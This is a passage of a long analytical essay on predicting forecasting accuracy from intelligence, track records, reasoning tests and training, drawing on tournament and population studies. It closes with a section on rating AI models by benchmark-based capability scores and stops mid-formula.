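The model can't show causation. The researchers suggest that more intelligent and knowledgeable people may have enjoyed the task more and so worked harder at it. In that case, part of the apparent benefit of intelligence came from enthusiasm, which an intelligent but busy adviser may not have.

Frequent updating also helped because questions stayed open for months, so people who came back to a question could use news that had appeared since their first forecast. When the researchers scored only first forecasts, frequent updaters no longer had an advantage, while the other predictors remained strongly linked to accuracy. So a client who wants a single forecast today should give less weight to an adviser's updating, and relatively more to intelligence and knowledge, than the table suggests.

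Tetlock makes a stronger claim for updating in his later book with Dan Gardner, also called *Superforecasting*. He says that commitment to updating and self-improvement is roughly three times as powerful as intelligence in predicting who becomes a top forecaster. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this figure and found none. In the table, the correlation for updating is a little over twice the one for intelligence.

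### The superforecasters

At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of participants superforecasters and grouped them in elite teams. Mellers and colleagues left them out of the analysis above, though including them did not change the results. Superforecasters scored higher than other participants on several measures of fluid intelligence and acquired knowledge, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. They were bright but not exceptional compared with the public. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, cites Tetlock and Gardner's book for an average IQ at about the 80th percentile, or just under 115.

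A correlation of 0.22 between intelligence and forecasting accuracy implies that the best forecasters are modestly more intelligent than average. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, the top 2% of forecasters are on average 2.4 standard deviations more accurate than the mean. Their expected lead in intelligence is 0.22 × 2.4, or about half a standard deviation, which would place a typical superforecaster above roughly 70% of the other participants in intelligence. A client who considered only exceptionally intelligent people would therefore miss most of the best forecasters.

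The 80th-percentile IQ estimate is hard to reconcile with the participants' scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. As a group, they matched MIT students, who are surely well above the 80th percentile of the public. But a three-question test places people only roughly, and the IQ estimate is probably rough too.

The superforecasters were not just lucky. Among thousands of people who guess at random, some will have an excellent year, but they should fall back to the average in the next. Kokotajlo reports from the book that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas luck alone would have kept only 2% of them in the top 2%. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

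Individual skill can't easily explain a figure as high as 70%. With a correlation of 0.65 and normally distributed scores, only about a quarter of one year's top 2% should make the top 2% again. The elite teams probably account for much of the difference, because they gave superforecasters better working conditions than anyone else had. The project's paper *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created".

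Forecasters who worked alone provide cleaner evidence of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reanalysed 515 of them from all four years of the project. They split each person's questions at random into two halves and found that accuracy on one half correlated at 0.74 with accuracy on the other. Luck alone would have produced a correlation near zero. They also cite lower correlations, 0.37 and 0.44, between forecasters' rankings in one season and the next. These may be lower because people's effort and free time change from year to year. Even so, they are stronger than the correlation with intelligence, which was −0.27 in the reanalysis.

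### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA later ran another tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, to find good ways of combining human judgment with computer models. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used it to test whether the earlier results held in two quite different groups.

The first season, in 2018, had 188 questions. The researchers studied 326 unpaid volunteers who had each made at least five forecasts. The volunteers took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a numeracy test, matrix puzzles like Raven's, and a number series test, in which people find the missing number in a sequence (for example, 30 after 2, 6, 12, 20). Combined into one factor, the tests correlated with accuracy at 0.20 to 0.22, depending on how the researchers scored accuracy. The correlation is positive because higher accuracy scores are better on the scale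 they used. Mellers and colleagues found almost the same result.

The second season, in 2019, had 398 questions and 547 forecasters, whom the researchers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. The number series test now correlated with accuracy at 0.30 and the numeracy test at 0.23 to 0.28. Each forecaster answered 55 questions on average, up from 14 in the first season, so luck affected their accuracy scores less, which may be why the correlations were higher. Education had predicted accuracy among the first season's volunteers but did not here, perhaps because only 11% of these forecasters had a bachelor's degree.

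The finding has held for both enthusiasts and paid workers. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's survey of 16 papers, most correlations between accuracy and a single test of fluid intelligence were between 0.15 and 0.30, and no other kind of psychological test predicted accuracy as consistently. But nearly all of this evidence concerns world events. In *Individual differences in the susceptibility to forecasting biases*, De Baets and Vanderheyden (2021) found no consistent link between cognitive differences and four common errors, such as optimism and expecting trends to flatten out. Intelligence may help more with judging whether a government will fall than with extending a series of sales figures.

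### How fast a track record overtakes the tests

Himmelstein and colleagues also measured how quickly past performance becomes a better predictor than test results. They ordered the questions by when they resolved, updated each person's record at regular intervals, and used both the records and the test results to predict accuracy on later questions. In both seasons, past performance was the stronger predictor once 20 questions had resolved. By that point in the second season, the average person had made only nine forecasts.

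In the first season, the number of forecasts a person had made was at first the most useful part of these short records. Past accuracy became the better guide only after about 40 questions. Volunteers varied widely in effort, and those who put in more did better. The paid workers had to make at least five forecasts per session, so their effort varied less, and for them past accuracy was the best guide from the start.

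It may seem odd that so short a record could be worth anything, when two forecasters can be hard to tell apart even after 50 questions. But a short record has to be only slightly informative to beat a test that correlates at 0.2 or 0.3. Suppose that people's scores on any two questions correlate at c. Records of k and m questions should then correlate at

c√(km) / √((1 + (k − 1)c)(1 + (m − 1)c)).

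In the second season, accuracy in the first half correlated at 0.54 with accuracy in the second. Each person answered about 27 questions in each half, which implies that c, the correlation between accuracy on one question and accuracy on another, is roughly 0.04. Accuracy on a single question would then correlate at about 0.15 with accuracy on the next 27, accuracy on five questions at 0.31, and accuracy on ten at 0.40. So about five scored questions should predict accuracy as well as the number series test does.

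This estimate assumes that the questions are unrelated and equally informative. It also depends on hundreds of other people having answered the same questions, which let the researchers judge whether a good score reflected skill or an easy question. A client who has only an adviser's raw Brier scores on five questions knows much less about the adviser's skill.

When forecasters had a longer record, adding their test scores did not improve predictions of their accuracy. The researchers built each person's record from the first 60 questions of the first season and the first 150 of the second, then predicted accuracy on the last questions of the season. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy. The tests here include questionnaires on thinking style and political knowledge.

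| Basis of the prediction | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Track record only | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

In the second season, someone choosing between two random forecasters would have picked the better one about 57% of the time using the tests and 68% of the time using the record.

Tests did much better when used to weight a crowd's forecasts. In the first season, the unweighted combination of 202 people's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.271 on the 0-to-2 scale. Giving more weight to people with better test results cut this to 0.239, practically the same as weighting by track record (0.238). The gains in the second season were smaller, from 0.339 to 0.331 with tests and 0.324 with track records. Tests often misjudge individuals, and many of these mistakes cancel out over hundreds of people, but not when a client uses tests to choose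 a single adviser.

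## Correcting the correlation for selection and measurement error

The correlations of about 0.2 between intelligence and accuracy probably understate the link in the whole population, because the volunteers had a narrow range of ability and because short tests and limited forecasting records introduced measurement error. Together, the standard corrections for these two problems could nearly double the figure, but the correction for the narrow range depends on a number that is hard to estimate.

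### Measurement error

Someone who takes an intelligence test twice rarely gets the same score, because lucky guesses, tiredness and the choice of puzzles affect the result. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest is error. Spearman also worked out how to correct a correlation for this error, by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The result is the correlation that error-free measures would show.

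In the Good Judgment Project, Raven's matrices correlated at 0.23 with accuracy, leaving out the minus sign. The reliability was 0.71 for Raven's and 0.88 for accuracy, so the corrected correlation is

0.23 / √(0.71 × 0.88) = 0.29.

Most of the increase comes from correcting for error in Raven's, since a test of 12 puzzles is a rough measure. The reliability of 0.88 for accuracy is close to what Atanasov and Himmelstein's data imply. Their correlation of 0.74 between two halves of a forecaster's record gives a reliability of 2 × 0.74 / (1 + 0.74), or 0.85, for the whole record. Using the correlation of 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next would raise the corrected figure to 0.34, but it would treat a change in someone's effort or free time as measurement error.

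The correlation of 0.29 is for intelligence itself, which a client never observes. A client who picks advisers by their scores on 12 puzzles is still affected by the error in those scores, so the client should correct only for the luck in the accuracy records. This gives 0.23 / √0.88, or about 0.25. Personnel psychologists follow the same rule when they estimate how well a hiring test will work in practice, as *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains.

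### Range restriction

Range restriction, which also limited Tetlock's comparison of experts, depends on the standard deviation of people's scores, not their average. If everyone in a country gained 15 IQ points, every correlation with IQ would stay the same.

Two groups can have the same average IQ even if selection has narrowed the range of IQs much more in one than in the other. If a tournament admitted everyone with an IQ above 95 and nobody below it, its entrants would have an average IQ of about 109 and a standard deviation two-thirds of the public's. If another admitted the best-educated 30% of the public, in a country where education and intelligence correlate at 0.5, its entrants would also average about 109, but their standard deviation would be 90% of the public's. Their IQs would vary more because the education requirement would exclude many bright people and admit many who are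 not especially bright. So we can't use the high average test scores of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters to work out how much their range was restricted.

The standard correction needs the ratio of the population's standard deviation to the sample's. If that ratio is U, the corrected correlation is

U × r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

With r = 0.29 and an assumed U of 1.5, the result is about 0.42. If the spread of accuracy among the volunteers is 1, intelligence contributes 0.29 and everything else contributes 0.96, since the squares of the two parts must add up to 1. In a population whose intelligence varies 1.5 times as much, the first part grows to 0.44 and the second stays at 0.96. Combining them the same way gives a total spread of 1.05, and 0.44 divided by 1.05 is 0.42.

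With a correlation of 0.42, the more intelligent of two random people is the more accurate forecaster about 64% of the time, up from 57% with the raw correlation of 0.23. The correction for range restriction raises the correlation because two random members of the public tend to differ more in intelligence than two random volunteers do, not because a given gap in intelligence matters more.

### How much was the range restricted?

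The assumed ratio of 1.5 looks high. The volunteers' Raven's scores had a standard deviation of 2.43, so the public's would have to be about 3.6. Scores on this test run from 0 to 12, and a perfectly even spread over that range would give a standard deviation of only 3.7. Bell-shaped scores would normally vary less. If the public's ability varies more but the test's error stays the same size, the public's standard deviation would have to be about 3.3, which is still very wide for a 12-point scale. The norm that Mellers and colleagues used for comparison doesn't show how much the public's scores vary, because it comes from first-year university students, who are also a selected group.

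Hiring research offers another comparison, since it also studies people who have already been selected. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) cites evidence that employees' standard deviation on ability tests is typically about 0.70 of applicants', a ratio of 1.43 between applicants and employees. It also cites a finding that applicants for a particular job vary about 10% less than applicants for all jobs combined, which would raise the ratio between the wider workforce and employees to about 1.6.

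But employers often select people partly for their ability, while the forecasters volunteered. Sackett and colleagues argue that selection on something other than the test itself usually restricts the range very little. They calculate that the effect becomes meaningful when the actual basis for selection correlates above 0.70 with the test and only about a tenth of candidates are selected. Having a bachelor's degree and an interest in world affairs probably doesn't correlate that strongly with intelligence. Still, the volunteers matched MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so they were clearly strongly selected in some way. A ratio between 1.1 and 1.4 seems more likely than 1.5.

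| Public's spread relative to the volunteers' | Where the ratio comes from | Corrected correlation | Abler of a random pair is more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No restriction | 0.29 | 59% |
| 1.11 | Invented tournament that selects by education | 0.32 | 60% |
| 1.43 | Applicants compared with employees | 0.40 | 63% |
| 1.5 | Assumption | 0.42 | 64% |

A bad guess at the ratio can mislead a whole field. For over two decades, psychologists cited a corrected correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance. Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31. Their main reason was that earlier researchers had measured range restriction in studies of job applicants, then applied the same large correction to studies of existing employees, which made up about 80% of the total. In a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, the estimate was 0.23, perhaps because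 jobs now depend more on teamwork.

Sackett and colleagues conclude that researchers without a sound estimate of the ratio should leave the correlation uncorrected. Oh and colleagues object that this amounts to assuming a ratio of exactly 1, which is also a guess and often a worse one. For forecasters, the sensible course is to report a range, here roughly 0.3 to 0.4. (The same problem affects comparisons among leading AI models, whose general capability scores lie close together.)

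### Estimates of life expectancy

A better check is to study people who weren't selected for ability. Dawson (2025), in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, used the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, a nationally representative panel of people over 50. The 3,946 participants gave about 30,000 estimates of their chance of living to a certain age, such as 75 or 85, over nine rounds of interviews between 2002 and 2019. Dawson compared these estimates with official life tables, after adjusting for health, habits and how long people's parents had lived. He measured IQ with a broad set of tasks, including memory tests, number puzzles and naming as many words of a given kind as possible.

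The average answer was off by 18 percentage points. For each additional standard deviation of IQ, errors were about 11% smaller among people who were too optimistic and about 9% smaller among those who were too pessimistic. People with lower IQs also gave less consistent answers from one interview to the next. Dawson told Dolan (2025), in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, that they were "just more wrong" in both directions, although he had expected them to lean towards optimism.

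These differences could have causes other than intelligence. Childhood illness, for example, might lower someone's IQ and distort their view of their own health. Dawson therefore used Mendelian randomization, which relies on the partly random inheritance of genes. He calculated a genetic score for each participant by adding up many variants that are each slightly linked to IQ, and looked only at the differences in IQ that this score predicted. Because parents pass on these variants largely by chance, the variants should be much less correlated with upbringing and circumstances than IQ itself is.

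The genetic analysis gave a larger effect, with errors nearly 20% smaller for each additional standard deviation of IQ. The estimate hardly changed when Dawson allowed for education, wealth and the participants' parental background. It is probably the source of the comparison in the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*, which reports that the lowest 2.5% of people by IQ make errors more than twice as large as the top 2.5%. Those groups are about four standard deviations apart, and four successive reductions of nearly 20% cut errors by more than half, while four reductions of 10% cut them by only about a third.

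Error in the IQ tests weakens the plain estimate but not the genetic one, so the genetic estimate should be somewhat larger. But it is twice as large, and test error could explain the whole gap only if the tests had a reliability of about 0.5, which is very low for tests with so many tasks. The genetic variants may also affect people's answers in other ways, such as through personality, which would violate the method's main assumption and could make the effect of intelligence look too large. The genetic analysis makes it more likely that intelligence improves people's estimates, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

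Dawson also scored the answers against life tables rather than actual deaths, so someone with good private reasons to expect a short life would count as inaccurate. *Who can predict their own demise?* (Bago d'Uva, O'Donnell and van Doorslaer, 2017) avoids this problem by comparing Americans' stated chances of living to 75 with whether they did. People with the lowest cognitive ability made the least accurate and least consistent predictions. Overall, the errors were larger than if everyone had said 50%.

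### Finnish men's inflation forecasts

Finland's army gives almost every young man a 120-question test of verbal, mathematical and spatial ability, and grades the results from 1 to 9. Good results can lead to officer training, so conscripts have a reason to try hard. *IQ, Expectations, and Choice* (D'Acunto, Hoang and colleagues, 2019) matched these grades with responses to a monthly survey that ran from 2001 to 2015. Each month, the survey asked a new random sample of Finns how much prices would change over the next 12 months.

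Men in the lowest group were wrong by 4.4 percentage points on average, and men in the highest group were wrong by about 2. Inflation averaged only 1.66%, so even the highest group did badly. The differences between groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, income, education and family circumstances.

Accuracy improved with intelligence much more at the bottom of the scale than at the top. The average error was only 0.6 points lower in the highest group than in the middle group, about a quarter of the total improvement. Much of the improvement came from avoiding extreme forecasts. About 20% of the lowest group expected prices to rise or fall by more than 5%, compared with 7% of the highest group. In the published version of the study, D'Acunto and colleagues add that men with low scores knew less about what inflation is and were worse at forecasting quantities that tend to return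 to their average.

The formula for range restriction assumes that each extra point of intelligence brings the same gain in accuracy. If the gains in forecasting world events also shrink towards the top, a study of able volunteers will understate the link in the general public even after the correction. The Finnish results for graduates are consistent with this. An above-average test grade reduced a man's error by 0.12 points if he had a college degree and by 0.28 points if he did not. Some of this difference may come from range restriction, since graduates with below-average grades were probably only just below average. But education may also make up for lower ability by teaching people what inflation is and roughly how high it usually is.

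### Do these studies support a correlation of 0.4?

Group averages can differ greatly even when the correlation is small. In the Finnish study, each additional standard deviation of IQ was associated with about 0.4 points less error, while individual men's errors had a standard deviation of roughly 3 or 4 points. The correlation for a single forecast was therefore a little over 0.1. A similar calculation for the English study gives almost the same figure.

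The population studies are still compatible with a true correlation of 0.42, because a single answer is a very unreliable measure of someone's skill. An earlier part of the Finnish survey interviewed the same men repeatedly, and forecasts made six months apart correlated at only 0.23 among men with above-average grades and close to zero among the rest. If a single answer has a reliability of 0.1, a true correlation of 0.42 would appear as 0.13. If the reliability is 0.3, an observed 0.13 implies a true correlation of only 0.24. The population studies therefore fit any true correlation between 0.24 and 0.42.

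They also tested only part of what forecasting world events requires. In both cases people had to put a number on an uncertain future, and it helped to know what is typical and to avoid extreme answers. But respondents weren't rewarded for accuracy and couldn't do research or revise their answers when news arrived. They also didn't have to weigh competing accounts of a conflict or judge what a government would do next. Tournament volunteers have usually mastered the basics that separated the lowest Finnish group from the rest, so intelligence may help them in different ways, and perhaps less.

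According to Dolan, Dawson thinks the result should hold for other kinds of probability but has no evidence for this. Dawson's earlier paper *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023) is a little closer to ordinary forecasting. It compared the financial expectations of 36,312 people in the UK with what later happened to their finances, and linked low cognitive ability to excessive optimism. But these people were predicting their own finances, which they know far more about than foreign elections.

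The paid workers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition provide the most direct test, because few of them had degrees and they answered real tournament questions. Their accuracy in the two halves of the season correlated at 0.54, which implies a reliability of 0.70 for the whole season. Correcting for luck therefore raises the number series test's correlation with accuracy from 0.30 to 0.36. If the test was as reliable as Raven's, correcting for its error as well gives 0.43. This calculation requires no guess about range restriction. However, it uses the test that performed best, which biases the result somewhat upward, and online workers aren't a random sample of the public. Still, it makes a population correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 believable.

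### Choosing from the public or from a shortlist

The corrected figure is the right one to use when choosing among members of the public, for example when recruiting forecasters online without asking for qualifications. The correction matters more when the gap in intelligence is large. At a correlation of 0.42, someone 30 IQ points above another person is the better forecaster about 74% of the time, compared with 63% at 0.23. A recruiter who has only the 12-puzzle test can't remove its measurement error, so the correlation falls to about 0.35 even if the ratio really is 1.5. The higher scorer of a random pair would then be the more accurate forecaster 62% of the time.

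Most clients choose from a shortlist of able people, so the uncorrected correlation of 0.23 is the better guide for them. Graduates applying for an analyst job probably resemble the Good Judgment Project's volunteers more than the public, so the higher scorer of two applicants would be the better forecaster about 57% of the time. If the applicants' ability varied only two-thirds as much as the volunteers', the correlation would be about 0.16 and the chance 55%.

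Clients who judge intelligence from conversation instead of a test predict forecasting accuracy even less well. Suppose that how intelligent someone seems correlates at 0.5 with how intelligent they are, and has no other connection with accuracy. If intelligence and accuracy correlate at 0.42 among the general public, then even in that group, seeming intelligent would correlate with accuracy at only 0.21.

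## Judging forecasters by narrower tests, training and habits

Forecasting takes particular skills, such as estimating how common something is and adjusting the estimate when news arrives. People with high IQs tend to be better at these, so the skills may explain some of the accuracy attributed to general intelligence. If so, a client would do better to test the skills directly. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, including Tetlock, have built a test to do this.

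### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Mark Himmelstein and colleagues first released *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* in 2024. The test takes an hour and combines real forecasting questions with short reasoning tasks. They report that it explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy, a correlation of 0.87. At that correlation, if two people are picked at random, the one with the higher score is the better forecaster 83% of the time, compared with 57% for Raven's matrices in the Good Judgment Project.

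The forecasting questions ask for numbers, such as the dollar's value in roubles on 31 May 2024, an example from *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). The forecaster enters five values, called quantiles, such as 84, 89, 92, 95 and 102. The outcome should have a 5% chance of being at or below the lowest value, and chances of 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of being at or below the others. The score depends on how far each value is from the outcome, with a heavier penalty when the outcome falls on the side the forecaster considered less likely. For the highest value, each rouble of error typically adds 19 times as much to the penalty when the outcome is above the value as when it is below, since the outcome should be above it only 5% of the time.

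The reasoning tasks came from a larger battery that the researchers tried out first. These are its main tasks, with invented examples:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Denominator neglect | Choose between a lottery with 1 gold coin in 10 and one with 9 in 100 |
| Bayesian updating | Say how likely it is that a box holds mostly red balls, after seeing some drawn from it |
| Cognitive reflection | A pen and a pad cost $2.20, and the pad costs $2 more than the pen. What does the pen cost? |
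| Numeracy | Work out the chance of rolling an even number on a loaded die |
| Coherence | Notice that rain on Monday can't be likelier than rain on Monday or Tuesday |
| Decision rules | Pick the cheapest phone with a battery rating of at least 4 |
| Resistance to framing | Give the same answer whether a treatment "saves 90%" or "loses 10%" |
| Time series | Continue a line on a chart |
| Number series, matrices | Find the missing number or shape |
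| Vocabulary | Pick the word closest in meaning to "candid" |

The Bayesian task has exact answers. Suppose one box has 60% red balls and another has 40%, and a ball is drawn from one of them, with each box equally likely to be chosen. If the ball is red, the chance that it came from the mostly red box is 60%. If it is put back and a second draw from the same box is also red, the chance rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%.

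In the main study, described in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, 1,194 people answered more than 30 forecasting questions over seven weekly waves. The researchers used forecasts from the middle of the study to predict accuracy in the first and last waves. Zhu and colleagues analysed 1,147 of the participants and found that these forecasts alone explained 66% of the variance. The reasoning tasks alone explained roughly 40% in an earlier version of the test, which explained just over 60% in total, according to Telling the Future, a newsletter by one of the original superforecasters. The shares overlap, so they can't be added. A rough comparison of 66% with the 75% explained by both parts together suggests that the reasoning tasks add only about nine points to the forecasting questions.

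The client therefore needs the forecasting questions, which take at least a month to resolve. Someone can take the test in an hour, but only the reasoning tasks can be scored the same day.

### Does the 75% apply to advisers?

The figure depends heavily on the question format. When participants spread probabilities over ranges (a rouble rate below 80, from 80 to 85, and so on), their middle forecasts explained only 17% of the variance in later accuracy, a correlation of 0.41. Zhu and colleagues recommend quantiles for finding talent because the scores contain less luck. But a client who wants to know whether a government will fall needs a probability, and skill with quantiles may not fully carry over to estimating one.

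The reasoning tasks also predicted accuracy far better than intelligence tests have in tournaments. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave the battery to 170 people recruited on Facebook. The average score across all 20 measures had a correlation of 0.70, in absolute value, with forecasting accuracy. Such an average is close to a measure of general intelligence, yet the correlation between general intelligence and accuracy in forecasting world events is probably only 0.3 to 0.4 in the general public.

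Misunderstanding probably explains part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues found people whose five values ran from high to low, or rose and then fell. People who misread the format this way, or who click through the survey without reading it, will do badly on every forecast and probably on the puzzles too. Enough such people would produce a high correlation that doesn't help compare two advisers who both understand the question. The questions may also favour good test-takers, because every question concerned a data series with a history, and knowing the usual range of such a series is most of what a forecaster needs.

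### How much is just intelligence?

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning still predict accuracy after controlling for traditional measures of general intelligence. It is hard to say how much these specific skills add, because the tasks that measure them also measure a good deal of general intelligence. In Merkle and colleagues' data, matrix puzzles correlated at 0.58 with the coin task and at 0.45 to 0.48 with the Bayesian task, which are strong correlations for mental tests.

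In *Bayesian Update*, Helmer (2026) found that scores on the easier version of the Bayesian task correlated at 0.44 with forecasting accuracy. The correlation was still 0.29 after Helmer removed the part of accuracy that a few of the best coin questions could predict, so the two tasks measure at least partly different skills. Also removing the part that intelligence predicts would presumably lower the correlation further.

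There is some reason to doubt tests meant to measure what IQ misses, although the forecasting test has at least been checked against forecasts. In *Rationality, superforecasting, and other psychometrics*, Leech, Yagudin and Grilo (2023) reviewed the most ambitious of these tests, a battery of about 20 subtests of rational thinking. Its total score correlated at 0.695 with an IQ-like measure, and they found no evidence that it predicted important outcomes better than IQ does.

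### Why weak forecasters are easier to spot

A test question gives the most information about people who have an even chance of getting it right. In the standard statistical model, that information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the person's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so a question that good forecasters get right 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information about them as about people with an even chance. Most of the tasks in the battery were easy in this sense, and Merkle and colleagues found that they generally gave more information about people of below-average ability than about those of above-average ability.

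The results for superforecasters fit this. Two-thirds of them scored above the 75th percentile on the Forecasting Proficiency Test, so selecting only the top quarter of scorers would miss a third of them. The top 20% of test-takers also forecast about as accurately as the superforecasters, though a fifth of an online sample is unlikely to be that skilled. The gap was probably small because people answered the survey only once, which gave superforecasters little chance to use their habit of following the news and revising their forecasts.

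Harder reasoning problems may not separate the best forecasters from good ones either. Leech and colleagues cite a task in which people choose the two pieces of evidence they would need to test a hypothesis. Superforecasters picked a correct pair 41% of the time, ordinary forecasters 36% and undergraduates 32%.

### Adaptive tests

The full battery takes about 103 minutes, and much of that time is wasted on tasks that are too easy or too hard for the person taking them. Merkle and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive version. Everyone starts with the most informative task. The computer estimates their ability from the result, then picks the remaining task that should reveal most about someone at that level. It can also account for how long each task takes.

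The researchers tested the procedure by simulating it on the results of 146 people who had completed every task. The coin task always came first, and the order of the later tasks hardly differed from person to person, so a fixed list of short tasks works nearly as well. The table shows the gains from extra testing time in the Facebook sample.

| Tasks | Minutes | Correlation with accuracy | Higher scorer of a random pair is more accurate |
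|---|---|---|---|
| Coin task only | 2–3 | above 0.5 | over 67% |
| Six quick tasks | 17 | 0.61 | 71% |
| The same, plus matrices and abstract reasoning | 38 | 0.67 | 73% |
| Whole battery | 103 | 0.70 | 75% |

In the larger study of 1,194 people, the whole battery's correlation was 0.67, even when the researchers scored people with settings from the first sample. So the result is stable, although the doubts about misunderstanding apply to both samples. A 17-minute test looks worthwhile for an employer screening hundreds of strangers. It would be much less useful for a shortlist of experienced analysts, who would all find the coin task easy.

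### Training and teamwork

The Good Judgment Project ran randomised experiments to find out whether forecasters could improve, which tests can't show. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes them. Some volunteers received about an hour of training in probability, which taught them to look for a reference class (a set of similar past cases), watch for common biases and average their estimates when they had several. Some discussed the questions in teams. Because volunteers were assigned at random, the groups were equally intelligent on average, so intelligence can't explain a difference between them.

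In the two-year data, the Brier score had a correlation of −0.17 with training and −0.30 with teamwork. For two groups of equal size, a correlation r corresponds to a gap of 2r / √(1 − r²) standard deviations, which is 0.35 for training and 0.63 for teamwork. A randomly chosen trained forecaster would then beat a randomly chosen untrained one about 60% of the time, and a team member would beat someone working alone 67% of the time.

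By comparison, one extra standard deviation on Raven's matrices was associated with only 0.23 standard deviations of accuracy. Taken at face value, an hour of training made as much difference to accuracy as a lead of 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles. That effect is remarkably large and deserves some suspicion. The data cover only people who stayed for both years, and those who stayed may have differed from group to group. Team members can also improve their scores by copying a colleague's good forecast, without becoming better forecasters themselves.

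*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* challenges the original conclusions more directly. It estimates each person's underlying ability from their forecasting choices and argues that the experiments didn't control for "method variance", meaning differences in scores that come from how people were measured. Timing is an obvious candidate, since forecasting a week before the deadline is easier than forecasting three months before it, and a talkative team might bring its members back to the website more often. This makes the experiments weaker evidence that training and teamwork improve a person's judgment, though a client who only wants accurate forecasts may not mind where the improvement comes from.

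### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used the tournament data to work out how these methods helped. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as always rating change too likely. Information is how much a forecaster's probabilities reflect evidence that bears on the outcome. Noise is the remaining scatter, such as when an analyst looking at the same facts says 60% on Monday and 80% on Thursday.

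A simplified version shows how all three affect the Brier score. Let p be the best probability that someone's evidence supports. If their forecasts have a bias of b and noise with a standard deviation of s, the expected score on the 0-to-1 scale is

p(1 − p) + b² + s².

More information moves p towards 0 or 1, which shrinks the first term. Suppose p is 70%, the forecaster is unbiased and s is 15 percentage points. The expected score is then 0.21 + 0.0225, or about 0.233. Averaging four such forecasters with independent noise cuts the last term to a quarter, for a score of about 0.216. If all four had the same 15-point bias instead of noise, averaging would not improve the score.

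The full model distinguishes noise from information by checking whether variation in people's forecasts tracks what happens. Satopää, quoted on the business blog Commoncog, gives the rule of thumb that about half of the gain in accuracy came from less noise, which leaves half for bias and information together. He also calls the gains "overwhelmingly" the result of noise reduction, which seems strong for a half. Training reduced noise but not bias, although correcting bias was one of its main purposes. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blog summary of the paper, describes the reduction in noise as small for training and large for teamwork. Teamwork also added information on short-range questions and reduced bias on long-range ones.

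This may also explain some of the advantage of intelligent forecasters. In the English study of life expectancy, people with lower IQs gave less consistent answers from one interview to the next, a sign of noise. If consistency is much of what intelligence contributes, a client can get some of it more cheaply by averaging forecasts. In a follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Even a client with one adviser could ask for the same forecast on two different days, without reminding the adviser of the first answer, and average the two.

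### What to check first

A client choosing a forecaster should look first for a scored record, even a short one, provided that other people answered the same questions. If there isn't one, the client could create it by giving every candidate the same dozen questions about prices, polls or other numbers due next month, and asking for five quantiles on each. Zhu and colleagues found acceptable reliability with as few as six questions. If the decision can't wait a month, the client can compare each candidate's answers with the average of a large group. Telling the Future reports that this works almost as well as waiting for the outcomes, though it will undervalue the rare person who is right when everyone else is wrong.

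Atanasov and Himmelstein rank working habits above psychological tests as a guide to forecasting skill, and frequent updating was the strongest single predictor of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. Habits are hard to observe before someone starts the work, but an interview can give some indication of them. Leech and colleagues suggest checking whether a person's forecasts change with the scope of the question. An adviser who gives a coup a 20% chance within three months, and an hour later gives it a 20% chance within two years, hasn't considered the time limit.

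IQ is the least useful criterion for choosing forecasters from a shortlist of able people. It is more useful for a large, mixed group of applicants, but the 17 minutes of quick tasks would work better than a general IQ test there, because they test the skills that forecasters use.

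## Judging AI models by their general capability

AI models are usually tested on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems in areas such as coding, mathematics and science, rather than on IQ tests. A general capability score combines a model's results on dozens of benchmarks. These scores predict forecasting accuracy across models much better than intelligence test scores predict it across people. However, much of that advantage comes from comparing weak models with very strong ones, and few clients have to choose between models that different.

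### How the score works

A simple average of benchmark results would be misleading, because different models take different benchmarks and because benchmarks wear out. Every new model scores near 100% on an old, easy benchmark, and every old model scores near zero on a new, hard one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which deals with both problems. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

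1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

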